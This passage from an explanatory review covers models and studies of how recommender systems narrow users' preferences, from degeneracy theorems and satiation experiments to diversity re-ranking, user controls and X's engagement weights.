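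When k is positive, mild likes and dislikes grow into extreme ones. When k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. In the last row, interest drifts without running away, since it rises to five times its starting level and then stops changing. (A k below −2 would make interest swing back and forth by ever larger amounts, which is hard to imagine in a person.) Whether interest runs away therefore depends on the sign of k, which is a fact about people, and the equation contains no ranking rule.

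Real reactions are less regular, so the paper's two main theorems allow for chance. Theorem 1 requires a threshold m such that

P(μₜ₊₁ > μₜ) > 0 whenever μₜ ≥ m

P(μₜ₊₁ < μₜ) > 0 whenever μₜ ≤ m

If a user above the threshold always has some chance of becoming more interested, a user below it always has some chance of becoming less interested, and a technical continuity condition holds, then interest is weakly degenerate.

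Even a user who keeps getting bored can meet these mild conditions. If k = −0.1 and b = 0, and each exposure adds a normally distributed random change with a standard deviation of 1, interest will eventually pass any limit, because a long enough run of random changes in one direction will eventually occur. Yet interest will lie within about 4.5 units of zero 95% of the time. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence that a user is trapped.

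Theorem 2 gives strong degeneracy. It adds a cap on the size of each change and requires that, for some fixed ε above zero,

E[μₜ₊₁ − μₜ] > ε when μₜ is high enough

E[μₜ₊₁ − μₜ] < −ε when μₜ is low enough

The theorem assumes that people who strongly like an item come to like it more, on average, with each exposure, by an amount that never shrinks to zero, and that people who strongly dislike it come to dislike it more. It follows that interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. The deduction is valid, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people react this way.

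*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) criticises the model for predicting infinite interest, but this objection is weaker than it looks. An appendix by Jiang and colleagues extends the results to a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching the end of the scale. In their simulation, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the level of interest, so an interest of 5 already means a 99.3% chance and further growth makes almost no visible difference. The doubtful prediction is that someone would click on the same thing almost every time, forever.

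### What the system can speed up or slow down

If some interests do run away, the recommender affects how fast. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added the step to the user's interest in the item, and passing the item over subtracted it. The team compared five algorithms, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

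1. The "optimal oracle" knows every item's step size and always shows the five largest.
2. The "oracle" knows the user's present interests exactly and shows the top five.
3. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a value at random from each range and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives a bonus to items with few showings and tries every new item first.
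5. The random recommender picks any five items.

The items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to about five items under every algorithm except the random one. Accuracy can therefore be harmful in this model, because a system that predicts the user's interests perfectly and always acts on those predictions keeps reinforcing the interests that are already growing.

Random selection still causes degeneration because it only spreads exposures across the items. Over 5,000 steps, it shows each of the 100 items about 250 times, whereas an oracle can show a favourite 5,000 times. An interest that grows with every exposure grows under both, but about twenty times more slowly under random selection.

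Jiang and colleagues cite Theorem 2 for their claim that every item in this simulation degenerates, but their own rule doesn't support this, because the theorem covers only items with a positive step. About half the items have a negative step. Clicking one of these lowers interest in it and passing it over raises interest, so interest tends back towards zero. The simulation therefore contains a good deal of satiation, and the better algorithms end up showing items that users don't tire of.

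Surprisingly, adding small random errors to the oracle's scores sped up degeneration. Without errors, the oracle keeps showing the five items that the user liked most at the start. With errors, it sometimes shows other items, and those whose appeal grows faster with exposure rise to the top. Larger errors slowed degeneration again because they made the selection more random. A little exploration can therefore help a system find the items that a particular user will like more with repeated exposure.

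The strongest protection in the model is a growing pool of items. The system fills five places per step, which makes 50,000 showings in 10,000 steps. If the pool grows only with the square root of time, from 100 items to 600, items have been shown about 83 times on average by then, and the average keeps climbing. If five new items arrive at every step, the pool reaches about 50,000 and the average is only about one showing per item. Linear growth thus makes it possible to cap how often a user sees any item.

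Adding new items to the pool doesn't guarantee that a system will recommend them. Both oracles kept recommending old favourites, so they degenerated at every growth rate tested. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only with linear growth, while UCB and random selection levelled off even with the slower growth.

The constant flow of new uploads to video platforms does not necessarily enlarge the pool of items in the sense that matters here. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, and they assume that interest in one item has no effect on interest in another. If a person is interested in conspiracy theories in general, a thousand new conspiracy videos are a thousand more exposures to the same item. The pool of topics would have to grow, and it grows far more slowly than the pool of videos.

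### Preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that items are independent. It models a system based on matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. The system multiplies a user's list by an item's, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score, s, which it converts into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. In this model, liking one item raises the scores of similar ones.

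The user's true probability of liking the item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

true probability = predicted probability + γ × α × r(s)

where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²). The user's sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and α is the room left between the prediction and certainty. Suppose the score is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance, but the true chance is about 79%. At a score of 3 the drift term almost vanishes, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions rarely change them.

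When the system retrains towards 79%, the score rises, and the true probability again moves above the new prediction. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user vector stays unchanged only if it is all zeros, meaning the user has no leanings, and that this point is unstable provided the items vary along every dimension. From any other start, the user vector gets longer at every step. If the item features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score becomes more extreme. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the items separated into near-certain likes and near-certain dislikes. This happened fastest for the more sensitive users, and the team concludes that the strength of the effect "is ultimately up to the user".

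The weak point is the formula for the true probability. Curmei and colleagues object that it makes people's real preferences depend directly on the system's estimate of them, which may get the causes wrong. For example, if the platform lost its records and reset every score to zero, the formula would give the user a 50% chance of liking each item, so a lifelong jazz fan would become indifferent to jazz. The formula also makes preferences drift for all items, including those the user has never seen. Because it always makes preferences a little more extreme than the system's latest estimate, the proof that the system can't catch up with them holds by construction.

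Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up an average of more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the team cut the recommender's scores for such videos to a tenth, leaving the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% overall. The experiment tested the effect of reducing exposure and did not measure whether anyone's liking for the videos had grown. The treated users may have interacted more because they had previously been shown too many of these videos.

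A more recent model adds confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks. In Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, the match between a user and an item is a number s between −1 and 1, and the chance of positive feedback is

(1 + s)^β / ((1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β)

where β is the strength of the bias. For a match of 0.5, the chance is 50% with β = 0, 75% with β = 1 and 99.6% with β = 5. Positive feedback moves the user's interests towards the item and negative feedback moves them away. In simulations on data from the review sites Ciao and Epinions, the range of recommended categories shrank over time, and a stronger bias shrank it further. Larger pools of items and categories kept it wider.

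Tang and colleagues describe the loss of diversity as inevitable. Their proof covers users who have no general tendency towards praise or criticism, and a system that ignores the interests of users' friends. In the linear form of the model, interest in a category then grows by the factor 1 + ηβn/m at each step, where η is the speed of updating and n/m is the category's share of all items. This is the straight-line rule again, with b = 0 and a k that is positive whenever there is any confirmation bias. The strength of personalisation drops out of this equation, so the drift comes from the model's assumptions about users, as it does with Jiang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions still need testing on real recommenders.

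### Boredom and satiation

Psychologists have studied repeated exposure for decades and found that it can make people like something more or less. The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like things more after seeing or hearing them more often. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra view of a fictitious product's shape raised its attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In other studies they review, pleasure ratings for a song fell by about 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and those for paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings.

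A common way to reconcile such findings is to suppose that liking follows an upside-down U, rising with familiarity and later falling with tedium. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles that found this shape overall but the opposite for sounds, where liking fell first and then rose.

Sguerra and colleagues studied how repeated exposure to a song affects listening, using logs from a large music-streaming platform. They tracked 124 songs from seven albums released on the same day in 2021, and 125,000 users who had been exposed to at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They counted a song as listened to if the user played it for at least 30 seconds. The chance of listening rose at first, peaked at about 12 exposures and then fell. For classic rock albums that most people already knew, the chance only declined.

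The rise is small. Based on the published coefficients, the fitted chance rises from about 79% at the second exposure to just under 80% at the twelfth, then falls to about 75% at the fortieth. The sample leaves out everyone who gave up on a song before 40 exposures, so it probably understates boredom. But someone who tires of one Adele song may still want more Adele, and fears about filter bubbles concern topics and viewpoints more than single items.

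Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, studied repetition of video categories, using a week of data from 7,176 users of the video platform Kuaishou. The more videos with the same tag a user had watched in the past hour, the smaller the share of the next one they watched and the less time they spent in its comments. Gao and colleagues regard this as proof that overexposure lowers satisfaction, but the cause could run the other way. People who skip a lot get through more videos in an hour, so they will have higher counts for that reason alone.

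A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), online workers read 50 comics from five series and rated each on a nine-point scale. Everyone read the same comics; 40 workers saw the series in rotation, while 38 saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. If tastes were fixed, the average ratings should have matched, but three of the five series scored higher in rotation, by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

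Occasional and daily comic readers responded differently, which the averages don't show. Occasional readers rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69. If this holds up, repetition reduces enjoyment for some people and increases it for others, so no single k describes a population. But each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people. The team also calculated its confidence intervals by resampling single ratings, as if ratings from the same person were unrelated, so the intervals are probably too narrow. And the study measured enjoyment over half an hour, not lasting changes in what people want.

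Several models can include a limit. *Ex2Vec* (2023) presents a recommender model based on mere exposure that includes satiation, and criticises earlier work that only moves a user's preferences in a straight line towards each item. Curmei and colleagues model mere exposure in this straight-line way, with each exposure closing a fixed fraction of the gap between user and item. In one dimension, this is the last row of the table above, with a negative k and a positive b. They combine this effect with a pull back towards a personal baseline and a response to pleasant and unpleasant surprises, and prove that preferences stay bounded whatever the system recommends.

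Bounded preferences can still be narrow. In simulations of mere exposure, when the recommender always showed the best match, the user's preferences settled on one item and stayed there. When it chose more randomly, they kept changing. So a negative k prevents interest from growing without limit, but the recommender still has a lot of influence over what a person ends up preferring.

### Looking for drift in real users

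None of these models bases its rule for how preferences change on measurements of people using a recommender. Jiang and colleagues list the lack of a good measure of interest as a main limitation, and Curmei and colleagues did not carry out the step of their method that compares predictions with data. A direct test would randomly assign some people to weeks of extra exposure to a topic, then measure interest in it while everyone gets the same recommendations. Each of the existing field studies lacks some part of this design.

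*Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used records from the shopping platform Taobao to compare 6,183 users who had clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw with 6,979 who had done so in at most 20%. It grouped users by the items they clicked or bought, and checked how these groupings changed over three months. It found signs of reinforced interests in clicks and weaker signs in purchases. But as in the MovieLens study, people chose whether to follow recommendations, and clicks can narrow while tastes stay the same. The weaker result for purchases is more informative, because purchases cost money and are probably closer to what people want.

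Recommendations can also change choices by informing people. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on a film platform. Showing people a film made them more likely to watch it, and recommending it doubled that effect. The study attributes much of the influence to information. A person who learns that a film exists and is probably good may watch it without any change in taste. Most models of preference drift leave this out and would count the new choice as a new preference.

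If recommendations had changed people's tastes, some of the effect should last after the recommendations stop. In the Spotify podcast experiment described earlier, most of the effect did not last, although Holtz and colleagues note that the number of podcasts on the home screen varied considerably in the following months, which makes the later data harder to interpret.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that was meant to get users of a large short-video platform to bed but kept them on the app longer. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. Randomly chosen users who received the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall during the campaign week. The increase continued for weeks after the boost ended.

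Luo and colleagues attribute this change to what the system learned, although it looks like preference drift. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, which left little data for correcting the error. When the campaign forced the system to explore, users responded well, and the updated system kept showing them related videos. In support, they report that feeds shifted towards this content after the campaign and that the effects varied with how much of it users had seen before.

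That explanation is plausible, and it fits a one-week campaign better than a lasting change of taste does. The two are hard to separate because a user who had just come to like celebrity videos would send the system the same signals as one who had always liked them. Keeping the old recommendation model for half of the treated users after the campaign would have helped. If their viewing of these videos had also stayed high, it would probably have been because their tastes had changed.

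## Design choices that widen or narrow what users see

Researchers can test whether recommenders contribute to the narrowing, or whether users alone cause it, by giving several recommenders the same simulated users. In the two-year simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, ItemKNN and SpectralCF produced quite different results. Newer experiments vary how a system represents items, how it assembles the final list and how much control it gives users.

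### Recommending by generating a code

Many recommenders give every item its own identifier and compute a score for each candidate. A *generative recommender* first turns each item into a short sequence of codes, like a library shelf mark. The first code usually stands for a broad group and the later ones for finer distinctions. Three codes with 256 possible values each allow almost 17 million sequences. To make a recommendation, a model similar to those that generate text uses the user's history to produce a sequence, one code at a time, and the system looks up the matching item.

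Because related items share codes, feedback on one item can affect many others. If someone buys a board game, retraining can make every item with the same first code more likely to appear. This could concentrate recommendations on one part of the catalogue or spread them over more items within that part, so it is hard to predict whether sharing codes narrows what users see.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* They used the Amazon records of 4,905 customers for office products and 19,412 for toys and games. A language model wrote a profile of each customer and then acted as that customer. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed five products, the simulated customer picked one, and the team retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. Every five cycles, the language model revised the profiles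 to reflect recent picks, so tastes could change.

The team compared two older models that score items by identifier, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. They measured the overlap between customers' lists using the same ratio that Chaney and colleagues used for users' choices. They also calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the recommendations were spread over the catalogue.

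| Model | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Older | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Older | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders make users less alike. That holds for both generative models on office products, but on toys, OneRec ended with more overlap between users than either older model. Popularity concentration generally rose under all four models. On toys, the generative models started far more concentrated than the older ones and remained more concentrated at the end.

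The variety of categories in each customer's list, measured as entropy, usually fell, and at first it fell fastest under the older models. The paper reports one exception, OneRec with the finest toy categories, where entropy stayed at 1.49 to 1.57 times its first-cycle value in all 15 cycles. This can't be right for the first cycle, where the ratio is 1 by definition. The figures may be entropies rather than ratios, calculated with natural logarithms, which can't exceed 1.61 for a list of five. The measure also covers only one list at a time, so a customer who saw the same five categories in every cycle would still get the highest score.

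Some of the narrowing was in the models' learned product codes. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. The entropy of the first codes fell by 53.6%, compared with 13.4% for the third codes, so TIGER was recommending from fewer broad groups while still varying the products within them. With OneRec, entropy fell more evenly, by 18.4% for the first codes and 13.4% for the third. Counting Amazon's categories can miss this narrowing because the learned groups don't necessarily match them.

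Engineers can derive the codes from product titles and descriptions or from records of who bought what, and this choice also matters. With TIGER on office products, codes based on purchases left far fewer distinct sequences in use by the end than codes based on text. Yang and colleagues suggest that popular products bought by the same people receive similar codes, which gives the feedback loop a concentrated starting point. But the type of code made little difference to OneRec on office products, and on toys the purchase-based codes preserved more variety at the finer levels.

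Larger models kept more of the codes in use. The team ran OneRec on toy products with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). After 15 cycles, the largest version still used 233 of the 256 possible third codes, while the smallest used only 70. Size made less difference on office products.

Every model in the simulation started with the same customers and histories, so the results support the claim that design can affect how much recommendations narrow. They don't establish that the item codes caused the difference, because OneRec is built on a language model and differs from SASRec in many other ways. Yang and colleagues say they did not isolate the causes. They ran each setup only once and did not check the simulated shoppers against real purchasing patterns. They also did not compare the models' accuracy, so some of the variety may have come from less accurate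 recommendations.

### Re-ranking for diversity

Engineers can also widen a list without replacing the model behind it. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one item at a time and gives each remaining candidate the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity

where similarity is measured against the most similar item already on the list, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose a chess video with a predicted relevance of 0.90 takes first place. Three videos compete for second place:

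| Video | Relevance | Similarity to first video | Score with λ = 0.7 | Score with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Chess openings | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.290 | 0.630 |
| Baking bread | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.530 |

The baking video comes second when λ is 0.7, but another chess video takes that place when λ is 0.9, even though the user and the predictions are the same. But re-ranking can only use the candidates it receives, so if the earlier stages supplied only chess videos, no value of λ could put the baking video on the list.

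In *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), who also built the confirmation-bias model discussed earlier, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They used an algorithm to sort users and items into communities with many links inside and few between them, and counted how many recommended items came from the user's own community. On data from the location-sharing service Gowalla, items from users' own communities made up 78% of their histories but 90% of their top 20 recommendations.

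The team then tested a version of re-ranking that penalises items from communities already well represented on the list, using four recommenders on each of three datasets. They measured accuracy by how highly the system ranked items that users had actually chosen, keeping those choices out of the training data. The share of same-community items in the top 20 fell in all 12 combinations, while accuracy fell in only five. The largest accuracy loss was with matrix factorisation on MovieLens, where the score fell from 0.227 to 0.215, or about 5%, as the same-community share fell from 59.2% to 54.2%.

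Tang and colleagues got better results by changing how the recommender is trained. They added a second network that predicts each user's and item's community from the list of numbers the recommender uses to represent it, and trained the recommender to make those predictions difficult. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, this cut the same-community share to 49.7% and raised the accuracy score to 0.259. In all 12 combinations, the top 20 recommendations became less narrow and more accurate.

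This matters because people often defend narrow recommendations by saying they only reflect what users like. If a different training method can predict people's choices better with a less narrow list, ordinary training must have been narrowing the list more than their preferences required. However, the evidence comes from old records and nobody saw the new lists, so the effect on clicks or viewing time could be different on a live platform. Communities also differ from topics, so a film from another community may be about the same things as the user's usual films.

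### Adding random items

The review by Areeb and colleagues cites advice to add occasional random suggestions, an even simpler remedy that may also increase users' enjoyment. But *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that small amounts of randomness don't help.

Researchers had a language model simulate 200 MovieLens users for eight rounds, retraining the recommender after each. In one run, they told the simulated users to broaden their tastes by also watching films that didn't match them, and in another, to rely on the recommendations. They then divided the number of film categories shown in the first run by the number shown in the second. They call this ratio "bubble escape potential" and interpret a low value as a sign that users have trouble escaping even when they try.

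Feng and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the recommended items with random ones. The ratio fell slightly at first, reached its lowest point at about 30% and returned to its original level only at about 70%. They conclude that mild randomness does not reduce filter bubbles and may reinforce them.

The ratio doesn't really support that conclusion, because it can fall even when everyone sees more variety. Suppose the adventurous users see 12 categories and the passive ones 8, a ratio of 1.5. If random items add three categories to each group's lists, the ratio drops to 15/11, or 1.36. The published results of this test include the ratio and the accuracy, but not the number of categories at each level of randomness.

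A completely random recommender ignores what users do, so it should show both groups equally varied lists and have a ratio of 1. Its ratio was instead 1.35, higher than the 1.24 of TiCoSeRec, one of the more accurate models. This is probably because the team set the adventurous users' activity to the maximum, so they looked through more pages and came across more categories. If so, the ratio partly measures how much users browse.

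The drawback of random items is that few people want them. Feng and colleagues held back one film from each user's history and checked whether it appeared among the top 20 recommendations. The film appeared for 25.7% of users with TiCoSeRec and 0.1% with random selection. A random item can therefore add variety to the feed without adding any to what the user watches. Random items may still provide useful data, since they greatly reduced the system's errors in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation.

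### Letting users steer

Users can also tell a system what they want instead of leaving it to infer this from their clicks. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gave each simulated user three stated interests, chosen at random from the main video categories, and varied how many of the first recommendations matched them. Diversity at the end was highest when all of the first recommendations matched. But real people might choose three closely related interests, which would give the system a narrower start.

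In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested user control of a news recommender with 102 American voters in late 2021. Participants first answered questions about 11 political topics, then voted up or down on 30 news articles, one at a time. The recommender updated after every vote. The articles came from 41 news sources and were rated from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative).

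Half the participants could only vote, while the other half could also open a page that showed, for each topic, the average political stance of the 200 top-ranked articles and the topic's share of them. This group could change both with sliders.

The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance of these 200 articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. They divided participants into thirds by the extremeness of their initial recommendations. Among people with sliders, extremeness fell by 0.43 in the middle third and 0.40 in the highest third, but rose by 0.15 in the lowest. Among people without sliders, it changed little in the middle and highest thirds and fell by 0.12 in the lowest. Some people therefore used the sliders to move away from partisan news and others to move towards it.

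The sliders did not preserve variety overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of political stances fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them. The design of the sliders may be part of the reason, because users had no way to ask for both sides. A user could ask for an average stance of 0 on abortion, but this could mean equal numbers of articles from both extremes or only centrist ones.

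Participants without sliders initially agreed that they had seen diverse views, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of their articles' stances. Those with sliders reported learning more about how news recommenders work, but enjoyed the system less. Each half had about 17 people per third, so the differences between the halves in extremeness are uncertain, and none would pass the stricter threshold that Liu and colleagues give for testing several hypotheses at once. The overall fall in diversity is clearer and passes that threshold in both halves.

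Large platforms now offer similar controls for topics. Instagram explains in a text on the Civic Tech Field Guide that ranking systems store content as coordinates that users can't interpret, but language models can describe a cluster of similar posts in words. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" uses these descriptions to show users the interests the system has inferred. Users can remove topics, add new ones and list what they want to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

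Facebook introduced plain-language controls for its main feed and short videos in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can type what they want into a chatbot prompt, and that the app may ask follow-up questions when they mark a post as interesting or uninteresting. The slider experiment suggests that such controls will widen some people's feeds and narrow others', depending on what they ask for.

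Many people may not know what to ask for. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of recommendation apps. All had noticed repetitive feeds, and nine had wanted something different but could not say what. Xie and Qi then built a system that describes the user's feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offers a few options to click, such as more travel posts or a complete surprise. In a laboratory study of 28 people, participants explored an average of 7.4 categories with this system and 4.1 with a chat tool that waited for them to start. Some of this gain was expected because the system was designed to suggest new directions, and the gain may not last outside the laboratory. But the result suggests that a control's effect depends on whether people have to think of the alternatives themselves.

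### When a stated wish conflicts with later clicks

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring and the reader loses interest in the illness, but the feed may keep showing articles about it. The reader can now ask for fewer of them. If they later open another one, the system has to reconcile that click with the earlier request.

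Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner, so an instruction alone may not determine what a user sees. Suppose a user asks to see fewer posts about an illness, and the platform subtracts 0.3 from the score of every such post. Suppose also that each one the user opens raises the predicted score of later ones by 0.05. After the user has opened six, the increases cancel out the subtraction, although the user never withdrew the request.

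Some instructions also expire. According to Meta, choosing "Show more" or "Show less" on Facebook only temporarily changes the score of a post and others like it. On the social network Threads, people can ask for more or less of a topic, and Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* suggests doing so to follow a live basketball game or avoid talk of a TV show. These requests last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That makes sense for a basketball game, but someone who wants a permanently broader feed would have to keep repeating the request.

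Designers can give more weight to what users say they want. In the slider experiment, 60% of an article's score came from its match with the user's stated interests and political positions, and 40% came from a prediction learned from votes. Trattner wants platforms to go further and keep an explicit pause or removal in force for its full stated duration, whatever the user clicks in the meantime. Softer requests to "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. European Union guidelines on protecting minors already recommend controls with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

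A lasting instruction to exclude a topic can stay in force after the user wants the topic back. Someone who removes every political topic during an exhausting election may never see those topics again, and a system that obeys the instruction can't detect that the person's interest has returned. An end date on the removal or an occasional reminder of what the user has excluded would avoid this.

### How much narrowing design can remove

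These comparisons show that the amount of narrowing produced by learning from behaviour depends on a system's design. The same simulated shoppers saw different ranges of products under different models, and changes to training made recommendations for the same MovieLens users less narrow. Designers therefore partly determine how much a platform narrows what users see, even if they don't do so deliberately.

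Designers may not be able to eliminate narrowing entirely. Popularity concentration generally rose under all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, and political diversity fell in the slider experiment whether or not people had the sliders. Neither study included a group without a recommender, so neither shows how much narrowing would have occurred anyway. A fully random feed would remove the system's influence on what each person sees, but it would not be useful as a recommender. How much narrowing remains in systems that people still want to use depends heavily on what companies train their rankings to achieve.

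## What the ranking is trained to maximise

Companies most often train their rankings to increase engagement, partly because they can measure it. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review, explains that platforms earn advertising money by keeping people entertained, but that this aim is too vague to determine which post to show next. Engineers therefore use predicted reactions as a stand-in, and someone has to decide how much each reaction counts.

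From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Werdmuller. Facebook eventually cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, and Werdmuller notes that this had no effect on engagement.

### The weights behind X's feed

The social network X has published more detail about its weights than other large platforms. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The formula is a weighted sum of the kind described earlier. X published newer weights in August 2026, and the table below gives a selection from the list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

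| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will react, and that the formula does not count the reactions a post has already received. Some readers were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Rare reactions also need larger weights to affect the score at all. So the weight on replies doesn't mean that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like.

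The weights still matter a great deal. Suppose X is choosing between two posts for one user. Post A insults the user's political party, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a reply and a 4% chance of a like. Post B explains a new law, and the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like. Suppose X could also predict how likely the user is to say in a survey that they want more posts like each one, and the predictions are 20% for A and 60% for B.

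| Weights | Score of A (insult) | Score of B (explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 5, like 0.5, survey 0 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Reply 1, like 0.5, survey 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Reply 5, like 0.5, survey 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Reply 1, like 0.5, survey 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The first row uses X's weights for replies and likes. Neither cutting the weight on replies nor adding the survey answer is enough on its own to put the explanation first, but doing both is.

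The weights that Foreground Digital lists include no survey term. The closest is the term for the "not interested" button, which could also reverse the order. If the user had a 1% chance of pressing the button for the insult and no chance for the explanation, the insult's score would fall from 0.52 to about 0.09, just below the explanation's 0.10. Annoyance can therefore lower a post's score, but only if the model predicts that the user will press a button rather than argue.

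X adjusts the scores after adding them up. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. For exploration, it also lifts one little-seen post from a small account to around 15th place. A later step penalises posts that are too similar to one another.

The published code can't show which posts the model expects a given person to reply to. The Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that the system's preferences now lie in the trained model instead of in the code. Researchers had already complained that the code X released in January lacked the transparency they needed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the weights, but researchers still have to collect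 real feeds to learn how the ranking affects them.

### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. Some took part more than once, so there were 1,730 pairs of feeds.

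The engagement feed was more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the chronological one, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The largest effect was on anger, which readers saw in 62% of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 52% of those in the chronological feed, according to the supplement to the preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

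Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. On this measure, they rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets in the feed were therefore not simply the ones people would have asked for.

The two feeds differ in more than the weights, however. Accounts that participants followed posted 57% of the tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 69% in the chronological one, so some of the extra hostility may have come from showing people tweets by strangers. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the engagement feeds. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, appeared 151 times in the chronological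 feeds and 1,387 times in the engagement feeds. Milli and colleagues mention a press report that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if the person did not, and 0 if the person was indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed, based on *stated preferences*, was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed.

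The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. Ranking by what people say they want may thus show them more like-minded posts and bring them closer to a filter bubble than the feed it would replace.

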